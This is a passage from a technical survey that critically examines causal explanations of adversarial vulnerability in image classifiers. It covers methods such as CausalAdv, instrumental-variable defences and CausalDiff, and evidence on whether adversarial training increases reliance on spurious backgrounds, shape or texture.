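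Style and label are independent in this graph, but they become associated once the image is known. The same happens in the sprinkler graph. Within one season, whether the sprinkler ran may be unrelated to whether it rained, but if the pavement is slippery and the sprinkler was off, it probably rained. For the animals, suppose that cows have dark coats and camels pale ones, and that half of each stand in the sun and half in the shade, so that knowing the light alone doesn't help identify the species. A patch of medium brightness is then either a cow in the sun or a camel in the shade, and anyone who also knows the light can name the species.

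This is the correlation that Zhang, Gong and colleagues call spurious. The correlation between cows and grass is different because it exists before anyone takes a photograph. Landscape could count as style in their graph only if grass were equally common behind both animals, and the landscape would then cause none of the failures described earlier.

### The attack as an intervention

The graph treats the perturbation δ as the output of a mechanism, δ := M(X, Y, θ, U), where U is randomness, such as the starting point in PGD. The intervention do(δ = 0) gives the ordinary data distribution P. Replacing M with a mechanism that picks the most damaging perturbation gives the adversarial distribution P_θ. This replacement is a soft intervention, because it changes how δ is generated without fixing its value.

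Zhang, Gong and colleagues then expand the label probabilities under each distribution as a sum over styles s:

P(Y | X) = Σₛ P(s | X) P(Y | X, s)

P_θ(Y | X̃) = Σₛ P_θ(s | X̃) P_θ(Y | X̃, s)

An attack could change either factor. They argue that it hardly changes the first, because a tiny perturbation cannot alter textures or lighting much, so it must change the second, the association between label and style for a given image. They conclude that adversarial vulnerability comes from networks' excessive focus on this association.

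The expansion is the law of total probability, which holds for any variable in place of s, so it doesn't support that conclusion. If every photograph had the same style, each sum would have one term and style could not correlate with anything. An attack could still make P_θ(Y | X̃) differ from P(Y | X), because the attacker chooses δ knowing the label.

The independence of content and style causes a second problem. Zhang, Gong and colleagues cite the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues as evidence that networks can do well by fitting style. The networks in that experiment learned features that predicted labels far better than chance. In the causal graph, style on its own predicts the label no better than chance, so those features can't consist of style alone.

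### From the graph to a training objective

If attacks work by making the two distributions differ, a natural remedy is to train the network so that they differ less:

minimize over θ: d( P(Y | X), P_θ(Y | X̃) ) + λ · Eₛ[ d( P(Y | X, s), P_θ(Y | X̃, s) ) ].

Here d is a distance between distributions and Eₛ is an average over styles. The first term compares the overall relation between image and label on clean and attacked data. The second term, weighted by λ, makes the same comparison within each style.

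Nobody can compute the adversarial distribution exactly, so Zhang, Gong and colleagues replace each distance with something a network can minimize:

1. They take d to be the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event.
2. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the clean and adversarial distributions is at most the sum of their distances from the network's own predictions.
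3. Pinsker's inequality bounds each of these by √(KL/2), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
4. They drop the square root and the factor of one half, arguing that this makes little difference unless the divergence is very large.
5. They estimate the result by the cross-entropy loss CE on training images and attacked copies of them.

The style term gets the same treatment, with a second classifier g that predicts the label from an estimate s(X) of the style. The main classifier h and the style classifier g share one representation. The full objective is

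E[ CE(h(X + δ), Y) + γ CE(h(X), Y) + λ { CE(g(s(X + δ)), Y) + β CE(g(s(X)), Y) } ],

where δ is the attacker's perturbation and γ and β are further weights.

When λ = 0 and γ = 0, only the first term remains, which is Mądry's objective. TRADES also sets λ = 0, but it uses a positive γ and replaces the label Y in the first term with a soft target, the network's prediction h(X) for the clean image.

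This match is the best argument for calling adversarial training causal, but setting λ to zero removes the only terms that involve style. The remaining objective requires correct or consistent predictions on clean and attacked images, which Mądry and colleagues formulated without a causal graph. The match shows that CausalAdv includes adversarial training as a special case, but it gives no reason to think that adversarial training controls style.

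Even with λ above zero, the objective aligns the association between label and style across clean and attacked data without removing it. If clean and attacked photographs count as two environments, this alignment is closest to the condition Y ⊥ E | φ. As with the greenness classifier, small attacks leave grass as predictive of the species as before. The association between grass and species is therefore already aligned, so the objective does not push the network to rely less on grass.

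### How the method estimates style

The training images have no style labels, so the method must infer style. The last layer of the representation, r(X), feeds a linear classifier with weights W_c, and the method treats the classifier's output W_c r(X) as content. It assumes style is Gaussian with mean W_s r(X) and a fixed variance. To make estimated style and content uncorrelated, it chooses W_s so that W_s M W_cᵀ = 0, where M is the covariance matrix of r(X). If r(X) is Gaussian, they are also independent, as the graph requires.

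Style is therefore whatever the main classifier leaves unused. A standard ResNet-18, one of the networks in the CIFAR experiments, ends in 512 features, and CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so content takes up at most ten directions and style takes up the other 502 or more. Nothing connects the style directions to lighting, texture or background. The Gaussian assumption is also doubtful, because the final features of a ResNet are averages of non-negative numbers and tend to cluster by class. If the features aren't Gaussian, they can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other.

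The loss on g also fits the graph poorly. It trains the network to make the label predictable from the style directions, on both clean and attacked images. If those directions held only style, and style were independent of content, g could do no better than chance, so any better result means that the network has put information about the label there. This is the opposite of what Jacobsen and colleagues did, who trained their network to make a second classifier of this kind fail. An auxiliary classifier that must also withstand attacks might improve robustness for reasons unrelated to style, for example by spreading the evidence for each class over more features.

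### Results

Zhang, Gong and colleagues call their extension of Mądry's method CausalAdv-M and their extension of TRADES CausalAdv-T. On CIFAR-10, with the usual budget of 8/255, they report:

| Method | Unaltered images (ResNet-18) | 20-step PGD (ResNet-18) | AutoAttack (WideResNet-34-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 83.56% | 51.92% | 49.58% |
| CausalAdv-M | 80.42% | 54.44% | 51.56% |
| TRADES | 81.39% | 53.64% | 52.46% |
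| CausalAdv-T | 81.22% | 54.55% | 54.09% |

On the ResNet-18, CausalAdv-M gains 2.5 points under attack and loses 3.1 on unaltered images. Switching from Mądry's method to TRADES gains 1.7 points and loses 2.2, about the same ratio, so CausalAdv-M may simply be trading more accuracy on unaltered images for more robustness. With λ = 0.2, CausalAdv-T beats TRADES on both measures, by 0.3 points on unaltered images and 0.4 under PGD, though these margins are close to the variation between training runs.

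Part of the gain comes from departures from the derivation. The headline figures were obtained with a neural network for g, whereas the derivation assumes a linear function. With a linear g, CausalAdv-M reaches 53.36% under PGD, and its gain falls from 2.5 points to 1.4. With the square root from step 3 left in, it reaches 52.98%.

CausalAdv's clearest benefit is that it reduces robust overfitting, in which an adversarially trained network's accuracy on attacked test images falls as training continues. Mądry's method drops from 51.92% at its best point to 46.38% at the end of training, while CausalAdv-M drops from 54.44% to 51.82%. Attacking the style term as well lowered CausalAdv-M's final accuracy by only 0.14 points, but running PGD for 100 steps instead of 20 lowered it to 48.05%.

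Hypersphere embedding, which modifies adversarial training by normalizing features and weights, achieves a similar gain without any causal argument. Zhang, Gong and colleagues list its accuracy under AutoAttack as 53.74%, 0.35 points below CausalAdv-T.

### The deep causal manipulation model

An earlier proposal, *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and Li, 2020), builds the causal graph into the classifier. It divides the causes of an image into three kinds: the label Y; manipulations M that someone could carry out, such as shifting or rotating a digit; and other causes Z, such as a person's handwriting. It defines a valid attack as an intervention on M that leaves Y and Z unchanged. This definition doesn't limit the size of the change, so it includes large shifts that adversarial training with small perturbations doesn't cover.

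Their model, deep CAMA, learns to generate images from Y, Z and M. To classify an image, it estimates the image's probability under each label and applies Bayes' rule. When the training data are clean, it fixes M at zero. At test time, the parts of the network that deal with M can adapt to unlabelled, manipulated images while the parts that deal with Y and Z stay fixed.

On shifted MNIST digits, deep CAMA was slightly more accurate than an ordinary network before adapting and clearly more accurate afterwards. Adapting to horizontal shifts also helped it with vertical ones, whereas training an ordinary network on one kind of shift made it worse at the other. After Zhang, Zhang and Li trained the model on shifted digits, setting M to zero made it redraw the digits in the centre of the image, so the model had learned to represent the shift in M.

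The NeurIPS meta-reviewer of *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020) called its causal aspect "somewhat decorative" and concluded that the method never uses its causal model for a true intervention or a counterfactual. No arrow points into M in the model, so intervening on M gives the same probabilities as observing it, as the paper itself states. The reviewer described deep CAMA as essentially a variational autoencoder, a standard type of generative network, with its hidden variables split into groups. The reviewer also noted that accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images was below 50%, and suggested that the model might seem robust only because its accuracy was already so low. The paper was accepted because the reviewer judged that its merits outweighed these problems.

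The objection applies differently to CausalAdv. Its training procedure does intervene on δ, since it attacks the images, but it never intervenes on style.

### Instrumental variables and double machine learning

Other defences borrow methods that economists use when they cannot run an experiment. *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network* (Kim, Lee and Ro, 2023) explains one of them with David Card's work on education and earnings. If ability raises both, as it may, comparing people with more and less schooling overstates the effect of schooling. Living near a college can serve as what economists call an instrument, because it makes people more likely to study but supposedly has no other effect on earnings. If all effects are linear, the effect of schooling is the difference in earnings between people who live near a college and people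 who live far from one, divided by the difference in their schooling.

In *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention*, Tang, Tao and Zhang (2021) apply this idea to images. They attribute adversarial vulnerability to confounders, patterns such as small edges and faint shadows that affect both the image X and the prediction Y. Their instrument is a mask that imitates the retina, which samples the centre of a scene more densely than the periphery. Their method, CiiV, views each image through nine masks and penalizes the network unless its features grow in proportion to how much of the image a mask covers.

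The mask is chosen independently of anything in the photograph, but a network's prediction depends only on the pixels it receives. A confounder can affect the prediction only by changing those pixels, so there is no separate path from confounder to prediction for an instrument to remove. The masks do improve robustness, but probably for another reason. On CIFAR-100, an ordinary network scored 0% under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Training with the masks alone raised this to 18.32%, and adding the penalty raised it to 23.05%.

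On CIFAR-10, CiiV scored 43.23% under the same attack without training on adversarial examples, about the same as PGD training (43.18%). It did worse than PGD training in a later comparison by Hua, Yan and colleagues (2022), *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network*. Under 20-step PGD, CiiV scored 48.48% on MNIST and 15.01% on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, while PGD training scored 69.84% and 41.87%. Their own method, which uses random noise in the features as the instrument, also scored lower than PGD training, at 53.71% and 14.06%.

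In the causal graphs for both of these methods, style or confounding patterns are a common cause of the image and the prediction, whereas CausalAdv's graph has no arrow from style to the label. These graphs contradict each other, but all three methods improve on some baseline, so we can't tell from an improvement which graph is right.

Kim and colleagues use the change that an attack causes in a network's features as the instrument. From this they estimate "causal features" that should predict the label despite the attack, and train the network to move its attacked features towards them. They added this step to five existing defences, each with three architectures and three datasets. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose in all 45 cases, by 0.6 to 3.9 points.

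The gains are consistent, but the feature change is a questionable instrument. To argue that it affects the outcome only through the attacked features, Kim and colleagues fed the change alone to the rest of the network and found an accuracy of 0%. Guessing among the ten classes of CIFAR-10 would give about 10%. The score of zero suggests that the change points away from the correct label, as expected, because the attacker uses the label to construct it.

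Double machine learning estimates the effect of a treatment when other variables influence both treatment and outcome, as when a patient's history affects both the dose of a drug and blood pressure. It fits one model to predict the outcome and another to predict the treatment, then estimates the effect on data that neither model has seen. Lee, Kim and Ro (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Vulnerability through Causal Parameter Estimation by Adversarial Double Machine Learning*, treat a successful perturbation t as the treatment and try to shrink its effect. After several approximations, they add this loss to an existing defence:

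τ CE(f(x + t), y) + CE(f(x), y), with τ = 1/p − 1,

where p is the network's confidence in the wrong class. An attack that succeeds with 90% confidence gets a weight of 0.11, and one that succeeds with 40% gets 1.5. In effect, this is adversarial training that concentrates on attacks that barely succeed.

On CIFAR-10, the method raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.5% to 55.6%, and its accuracy on unaltered images from 83.1% to 84.5%. When Lee and colleagues also included unsuccessful perturbations, accuracy under attack was only 49.2%, so the gain depends on leaving them out. The causal interpretation is harder to defend. Double machine learning is designed for treatments that the researcher did not assign, but here the training procedure assigns the perturbation, and its effect can be measured directly by running the network with and without it.

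### Later causal defences

In *CausalDiff*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) use a causal graph much like CausalAdv's but omit the attacker, because they argue that modeling particular attacks protects poorly against others. They train a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to build each image from two sets of features. One set predicts the label, and a penalty discourages the two sets from sharing information. At test time, the model cleans the image, then classifies it using only the features that predict the label.

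They tested the penalty separately on artificial data that followed their graph. Under the strongest attack, the model scored at least 71.8% with the penalty and 61.4% without it. This result supports separating the two sets of features when the graph is correct, but it can't show that the graph is correct for photographs. On CIFAR-10, CausalDiff averaged 86.39% over several attacks it had not trained on. That average is not comparable with the AutoAttack scores above.

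In *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for spurious features in the image background. They studied a variant of adversarial training that also uses images altered to make the network more confident in the correct answer. These alterations shifted the network's attention from the object to the background. However, the background was not always harmful. When they removed it from 50 images of each ImageNet class, accuracy fell for many classes but barely changed or rose for others.

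HICAT replaces the object with noise and measures how much the remaining background supports the correct label. It then subtracts some of the background's influence, adjusting the amount for each image. In its developers' tests on CIFAR and ImageNet, HICAT was more robust than the methods they compared it with. Unlike CausalAdv, it manipulates the feature it treats as spurious and measures the effect, but it needs an estimate of where the object is.

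Earlier work found that adversarial training can make networks less robust to distribution shift. If adversarial vulnerability came from reliance on spurious correlations, training that reduces the vulnerability should also improve this robustness. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) builds on the earlier finding and identifies exceptions at small perturbation budgets.

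## Does adversarial training reduce reliance on spurious features?

In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) argue that adversarial training often makes a model rely more on spurious features, whereas CausalAdv's explanation of adversarial vulnerability implies the opposite. They prove their result for linear regression, then test for the same effect in image classifiers. Other researchers report that adversarially trained networks rely more on shape, or perform better on some kinds of new data. Most of these findings are compatible because they concern different distribution shifts.

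### A linear model with a redundant feature

In the linear model, the label is a number,

Y = ⟨X, θ*⟩ + W,

where X is a list of features, θ* holds their true weights, ⟨X, θ*⟩ is the weighted sum and W is noise. Features and noise are Gaussian with mean zero. The true weights of the spurious features X_S are zero, so the label depends only on the core features X_C, and Y ⊥ X_S | X_C holds. The spurious features still correlate with the label because they correlate with the core ones. Given enough data, ordinary least-squares regression recovers θ* and gives the spurious features no weight.

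Adversarial training looks for the weights θ with the lowest expected squared error after an attack,

E[ max (Y − ⟨X + δ, θ⟩)² ], with the maximum over all δ such that ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε.

Moayeri and colleagues prove that this loss equals

c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖_q)²,

with c₁ = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 and c₂ = 1 − c₁² ≈ 0.36. Here σ² is the expected squared error without an attack, and ‖·‖_q is the dual of the attacker's norm, meaning that 1/p + 1/q = 1. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the sum of the absolute values, and the dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞. The proof has three steps:

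1. Let r = Y − ⟨X, θ⟩ be the error before the attack. A perturbation δ changes it by ⟨δ, θ⟩. By Hölder's inequality this change is never larger than ε‖θ‖_q, and some permitted δ reaches that limit in whichever direction makes the error worse. The worst squared error is therefore (|r| + ε‖θ‖_q)².
2. The error r is Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ² = (θ − θ*)ᵀΣ(θ − θ*) + σ_w², where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features and σ_w² the variance of the noise. The average of r² is then σ², and the average of |r| is c₁σ.
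3. Expanding the square and averaging gives σ² + 2c₁σε‖θ‖_q + ε²‖θ‖_q². Splitting the first term into c₁²σ² + c₂σ² and completing the square gives the formula.

The loss added by the attack depends on how large the weights are, regardless of whether they belong to core or spurious features. A model can therefore lower its loss by finding weights with a smaller norm that predict almost as well, which a spurious feature makes possible when it is closely correlated with a core one.

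Take one core and one spurious feature, each with variance 1, and let their correlation be 0.9. The true weights are (1, 0), the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the budget ε is 0.5. Compare a core predictor with weights (1, 0) and a mixed predictor with weights (0.5, 0.5). Without an attack, the core predictor's squared error is 0.01, and the mixed predictor's is 0.25 + 0.25 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.06. The formula gives these losses under attack:

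| Attacker's norm | Core predictor (1, 0) | Mixed predictor (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 0.340 | 0.220 |
| ℓ2 | 0.340 | 0.323 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.340 | 0.505 |

An ℓ2 attacker can shift the core predictor's output by 0.5 but the mixed predictor's by only 0.35, because the attacker has to divide the perturbation between two features. This reduction outweighs the mixed predictor's larger ordinary error. An ℓ1 attacker is limited in the total change across all features, so mixing reduces the shift even more. An ℓ∞ attacker can move both features by the full 0.5, so mixing doesn't reduce the shift, and the core predictor does better because its ordinary error is smaller.

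Neither predictor is optimal. Against the ℓ2 attacker, the lowest loss is 0.264, at weights of about (0.69, 0.25). The best predictor that ignores the spurious feature gives the core feature a weight of 0.93 and has a loss of 0.322. The optimum has the form of ridge regression, which penalizes large weights and so spreads weight over correlated features.

Under ℓ∞ attack, the result depends on the scale of the features. If the spurious feature is three times as large, the mixed predictor can make the same predictions with a weight of only 1/6 on it, and its loss falls from 0.505 to 0.301, below the core predictor's. For two features like these, differentiating the loss shows that the ℓ∞ optimum uses the spurious feature exactly when the spurious feature's standard deviation times the correlation exceeds the core feature's standard deviation. The same applies to the classifier that averages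 the greenness of the background, whose cue is too large for a permitted attack to reverse.

If the correlation between the two features changes from 0.9 to −0.9 in a new environment, the mixed predictor's squared error without any attack rises from 0.06 to 0.96, almost as bad as the 1.01 from always predicting zero. The core predictor's error stays at 0.01. Even with the weights that are optimal against the ℓ2 attacker, the error rises from 0.03 to 0.31. Treated as a representation φ, the mixed prediction violates Y ⊥ E | φ because the spread of labels around it differs between the environments, while the core feature satisfies the condition.

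Moayeri and colleagues find the same pattern in simulations with two core and three spurious features. Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, the spurious features' share of the squared weights grows with the attack budget. When the correlations are disturbed at test time, models trained on all the features lose more accuracy than models restricted to the core ones.

The theorem describes the ideal solution with unlimited data. It assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input, which is roughly true of backgrounds but not of an object's colour. It also assumes that the core features determine the label up to noise, whereas in object recognition the label is usually a cause of the image. Experiments are needed to determine whether deep networks behave the same way.

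### Twenty adversarially trained networks

Moayeri and colleagues tested twenty adversarially trained ImageNet networks from Salman, Ilyas and colleagues' *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020). Each is a ResNet-18 or ResNet-50 trained against either ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attacks at one of five perturbation budgets. The baselines are the same two architectures with ordinary training.

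Moayeri and colleagues first compared two kinds of shift. ImageNet-C applies corruptions such as noise and blur to whole ImageNet pictures, so a fish still appears in water. For ObjectNet, workers photographed household objects in their own homes, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Adversarially trained networks are already less accurate on ImageNet, so the researchers divided each network's accuracy on the shifted images by its ImageNet accuracy. This ratio was roughly the same for all the networks on ImageNet-C, but it was lower for the adversarially trained ones on ObjectNet.

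They attribute the ObjectNet result to spurious features, but it has at least two other possible explanations. A chair photographed from above has a different outline, so a network that relied more on shape could also do worse. The lower ratio could also reflect lower accuracy on ImageNet, where the two ordinary networks classify 69.8% and 75.8% of images correctly and the ResNet-50 with the largest ℓ∞ budget classifies 54.5%. Without ordinary networks of similarly low accuracy for comparison, it is unclear how much of the lower ratio comes from adversarial training itself.

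ImageNet-9 isolates the background better. It groups ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes and pastes each object onto another picture's background. In one version the new background comes from the same class, and in the other it comes from a random class. The drop in accuracy between the two versions, called the background gap, measures how much a network depends on the link between background and class. Nine of the ten ℓ2 models had a larger gap than the ordinary network, but only five of the ten ℓ∞ models did. The ResNet-50 with the largest ℓ2 budget lost 18.9% of its accuracy with random backgrounds, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

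The Waterbirds benchmark consists of pictures of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In 95% of the training pictures, the background matches the type of bird. Moayeri and colleagues kept each network's features fixed and trained only a new final layer on these pictures. All ten networks adversarially trained with ℓ2 perturbations, and six of the ten trained with ℓ∞ perturbations, then had a larger accuracy gap than ordinary networks between birds on matching and mismatched backgrounds. Because the final layer was new, this test measures which features are most useful to a classifier trained on biased data. A network can therefore do badly on it even if its original classifier ignored backgrounds.

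Moayeri and colleagues also added noise to either the object or its surroundings and measured which hurt accuracy more. With ℓ2 training, larger perturbation budgets made networks less sensitive to the object relative to the rest of the picture on both datasets. With ℓ∞ training, this happened on ten broad classes but not on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They suggest that backgrounds differ less between 1,000 fine-grained classes, so a smaller perturbation can turn one class's typical background into another's. That would fit the linear model, in which ℓ∞ training preserves reliance on a spurious feature only if the feature is large, but they did not measure the scale of the backgrounds.

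The evidence that adversarial training increases reliance on spurious features is fairly strong for ℓ2 training and mixed for ℓ∞ training. Tests on wider networks gave a similar result. With the largest ℓ2 budget, the background gap was 50% larger than with ordinary training, but some ℓ∞ models had smaller gaps. Lower overall accuracy may partly explain the smaller gaps, since a less accurate network has less accuracy to lose.

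### A spurious cue that improves robustness

In another experiment, Moayeri and colleagues tested whether a spurious correlation makes a network easier to attack. They tinted CIFAR-10 images by raising the red or green channel by a quarter of its range. Most images from the first five classes became redder and most from the other five became greener, while the rest got the opposite tint. They used standard training to fit ResNet-18s to versions of the dataset with different ratios of majority to minority tints, up to 19 to 1, and then attacked the networks on test images with the same link between tint and class.

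The stronger the link, the more accurate the network was under attack. The strongest link improved accuracy over no link by up to four times as much under attack as on unattacked images. Making images brighter or darker instead of tinting them had the same effect. The tint probably helps because it is large. At a quarter of the range, it is about eight times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. An attacker within that budget can obscure the evidence for a cat but can't turn a red tint into a green one.

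This is a counterexample to the general claim that spurious correlations cause adversarial vulnerability, though some of them still might. Moayeri and colleagues note that the features that helped in their tests may differ from the faint patterns that earlier researchers blamed. The extra robustness also depends on each tint indicating the same class in testing as in training. A network that uses the tint would do worse on a test set with the colours reversed, even without an attacker.

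### When ℓ∞ perturbations help

Moayeri and colleagues' theory can't explain why some models adversarially trained with ℓ∞ perturbations rely less on backgrounds than normally trained models. In their linear setting, ordinary regression already gives spurious features zero weight, so adversarial training cannot reduce that weight. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* analyzes a setting in which ordinary training produces a model that relies on the spurious feature.

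In that model, the label y is +1 or −1. The core feature is Gaussian with mean +μ₁ for one class and −μ₁ for the other. The spurious feature is Gaussian with mean +μ₂ or −μ₂, and the sign of its mean matches the label with probability ζ. Because the core feature is noisy, the spurious one adds information about the label, so Y ⊥ X_S | X_C fails and even the best linear classifier uses both. The paper measures each feature's separability by m = μᵀΣ⁻¹μ, which is large when the feature's two Gaussians are far apart relative to their spread.

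Standard adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attack changes whenever the network does. The paper replaces it with a two-stage proxy:

1. Train a linear classifier on the original data.
2. Perturb each training example once, in the direction that most reduces this classifier's margin.
3. Train a second linear classifier on the perturbed examples.
4. Compare the two classifiers on test data in which the spurious feature agrees with the label only half the time.

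With an ℓ2 limit, the perturbation is proportional to the classifier's weights, so it mostly changes the features that the classifier uses most. With an ℓ∞ limit, it moves every feature by the same amount. As a simplified example, suppose that μ₁ and μ₂ are both 1 and that the spurious feature agrees with the label 60% of the time. The core feature multiplied by the label then averages 1, and the spurious feature multiplied by the label averages 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.1 lowers both averages by 0.1, which removes a tenth of the core feature's signal but half of the spurious feature's. Training with an ℓ∞ limit can therefore make the classifier rely less on the spurious feature.

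The advantage reverses when the spurious feature is both large and reliable. If μ₂ is 2 and agreement is 95%, the spurious average is 1.8. The same perturbation removes about 6% of it, compared with 10% of the core feature's signal. The result depends on both the correlation and the size of the spurious feature, much as in the linear regression.

The paper's full analysis, which solves for the optimal classifiers, is consistent with this. When the bias is severe and the spurious feature is easier to separate than the core one, both kinds of perturbation reduce accuracy on the balanced test data. ℓ∞ perturbations can raise this accuracy when the bias is moderate, or when the bias is severe but the core feature is easier to separate. For ℓ2 perturbations, the paper finds no consistent region where accuracy improves.

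These results come from linear classifiers on synthetic data with two features and small perturbations. The paper also reports similar patterns for standard adversarial training, which perturbs at every step, so the proxy seems adequate on this data. It has no experiments on images, because nobody has a good way to measure the separability of a background in real photographs. The model could explain the mixed ℓ∞ results on ImageNet-9, but testing that would require such a measurement.

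### Shape, texture and background

Several groups have found that adversarially trained networks rely more on shape. The debate started with *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), which used images in which shape and texture conflict. When shown a cat with elephant skin, an ordinary ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%. People mostly classify such images by shape.

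Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested adversarially trained ResNet-18s on altered photographs. To remove texture, they repainted the photographs in the style of random paintings, which leaves the large outlines in place. To remove shape, they cut the photographs into squares and shuffled the squares. They also tested an ordinary network, deliberately undertrained so that its accuracy on unaltered photographs was about as low as the adversarially trained networks'. The ObjectNet comparison has no such control.

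On repainted pictures from Tiny ImageNet, the ordinary network kept 7.3% of its correct answers, the undertrained one kept 7.2%, and the adversarially trained ones kept 15% to 21%. The gap was smaller on Caltech-256, another collection of object photographs, where the ordinary network kept 16.8% and the adversarially trained ones kept 20% to 23%. Shuffling the squares usually hurt the adversarially trained networks more. The undertrained network's results rule out low accuracy as the explanation for these differences.

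*The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) repeated the conflict test with three architectures trained on full ImageNet. When a network's answer matched either the shape or the texture, it matched the shape 67% of the time after adversarial training and 25% after ordinary training. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 also recognized more silhouettes than the ordinary one, 22% compared with 4%, when both were tested on silhouettes of pictures they had both classified correctly.

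The conflict test has weaknesses. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out that its images spread the texture over the background as well as the object, and that the texture carries colour and fragments of shape. They instead removed one type of feature at a time. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed out texture, but only 28% when they broke up local shapes by shuffling small squares of the image. It is therefore doubtful that ordinary networks are biased towards texture. The difference between ordinary and adversarially trained networks on the conflict test still needs an explanation, though, and Zhang and Zhu's results do not depend on that test.

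Relying more on shape does not imply relying less on backgrounds. The shape tests mostly compare an object's outline with its fine surface pattern, and that pattern may well be a core feature. Zhang and Zhu's experiments with filtered images suggest how reliance on shape and reliance on backgrounds can grow together. When they removed all fine detail from Caltech-256 pictures, an adversarially trained network kept 71.1% of its correct answers, compared with 15.8% for the ordinary network. When they kept only the fine detail, the figures were 3.6% and 16.5%. Adversarial training seems to favor coarse patterns over fine ones, which makes sense because small perturbations can easily overwrite fine detail. Coarse patterns include backgrounds such as a green field as well as the outlines of objects.

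A preference for shape also doesn't reliably predict accuracy on new data. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training. Overall, networks with a stronger preference for shape were less accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Among the adversarially trained networks, accuracy rose and then fell as the preference for shape grew. On sketches, cartoons and other renditions, the most accurate of these gave shape and texture about equal weight. The preference for shape also rose with the training budget, so comparing these networks can't separate their effects on accuracy.

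### Corruptions and other nearby shifts

Adversarial training has a clearer benefit when the shift consists of small changes to each input. In *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021) prove that if a model's loss hardly changes under small perturbations of its training inputs, its loss is also bounded on every distribution within a small Wasserstein distance. Their bound does not grow with the size of the network, unlike Sinha and colleagues' bound. It is too loose to be informative when the distance is large, as in Yi and colleagues' example of photographs and cartoons, which differ in most of their pixels. A change of landscape is also too large for this bound, as it was for Sinha and colleagues' guarantee.

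In their experiments, they trained ResNet-34s on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10-C, which applies fifteen corruptions. At the highest severity, accuracy was as follows:

| Training | Unaltered | Gaussian noise | Fog | Contrast | Average of all corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 34.8% | 67.0% | 36.8% | 57.8% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 94.9% | 70.4% | 51.1% | 19.5% | 71.0% |
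| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 93.5% | 80.2% | 41.0% | 16.1% | 73.8% |

The average gain from adversarial training is large, but it comes mainly from images with noise, blur and similar damage to fine detail. Performance got worse under fog and low contrast, probably because these shrink the differences between neighbouring pixels. If a change in contrast reduces an edge from 20/255 to 4/255, the edge becomes smaller than the perturbations that a network learns to ignore when trained with a budget of 8/255.

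Results on ImageNet-C conflict. Yi and colleagues report that ℓ2 adversarial training raised average accuracy from 15.0% to 36.3%. Chen and colleagues found a gain for one of three architectures and losses for the other two, and Moayeri and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNet-C was roughly proportional to accuracy on unaltered images. The perturbation budget probably explains part of the difference. Yi and colleagues' ℓ2 training barely reduced accuracy on unaltered images, while Chen and colleagues' ResNet-50 lost 18 points. Yi and colleagues also found that accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rises with the budget at first and then falls. The accuracy of their baseline, an ordinary ResNet-34, also looks unusually low. Chen and colleagues' figures imply that an ordinary ResNet-50 classifies at least 31% of the corrupted images correctly, about twice the ResNet-34's 15.0%, and the difference in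 size is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Yi and colleagues also tested natural shifts in text. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model, with perturbations to the numerical vectors that represent words. For the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, they trained it on telephone conversations and tested it on letters. Accuracy was 82.5% with ordinary training and 83.8% to 84.1% with adversarial training. With adversarial training, a classifier that learned from critics' short film reviews also did about one point better on long reviews by the public. Results were mixed on a task that scores how similar two sentences are. These shifts change vocabulary and style at the same time, so we can't tell from the gains whether the model relied less on any particular spurious feature.

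### Transfer to new tasks

Salman and colleagues studied transfer learning, in which a network trained on one task is the starting point for another. They kept the features of ImageNet networks fixed and trained a new linear classifier for each of twelve other image collections. Features from adversarially trained networks gave higher average accuracy on all twelve. Accuracy rose from 81.3% to 95.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 38.5% to 44.2% on photographs of aircraft, but the difference was negligible on textures and flowers. The gains were smaller when they retrained the whole network instead. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 97.7% to 98.7%, and there was no clear difference on four of the collections.

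Salman and colleagues chose the best perturbation budget separately for each dataset. Large budgets worked best on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, while budgets about ten times smaller worked best on most of the others. The reason seems to be resolution, because CIFAR images are tiny and enlarging them to ImageNet size leaves only coarse patterns. When the researchers shrank the other datasets' images to CIFAR size and enlarged them again, large budgets worked best on those too. The best features for a new task thus depend on how much fine detail the task requires.

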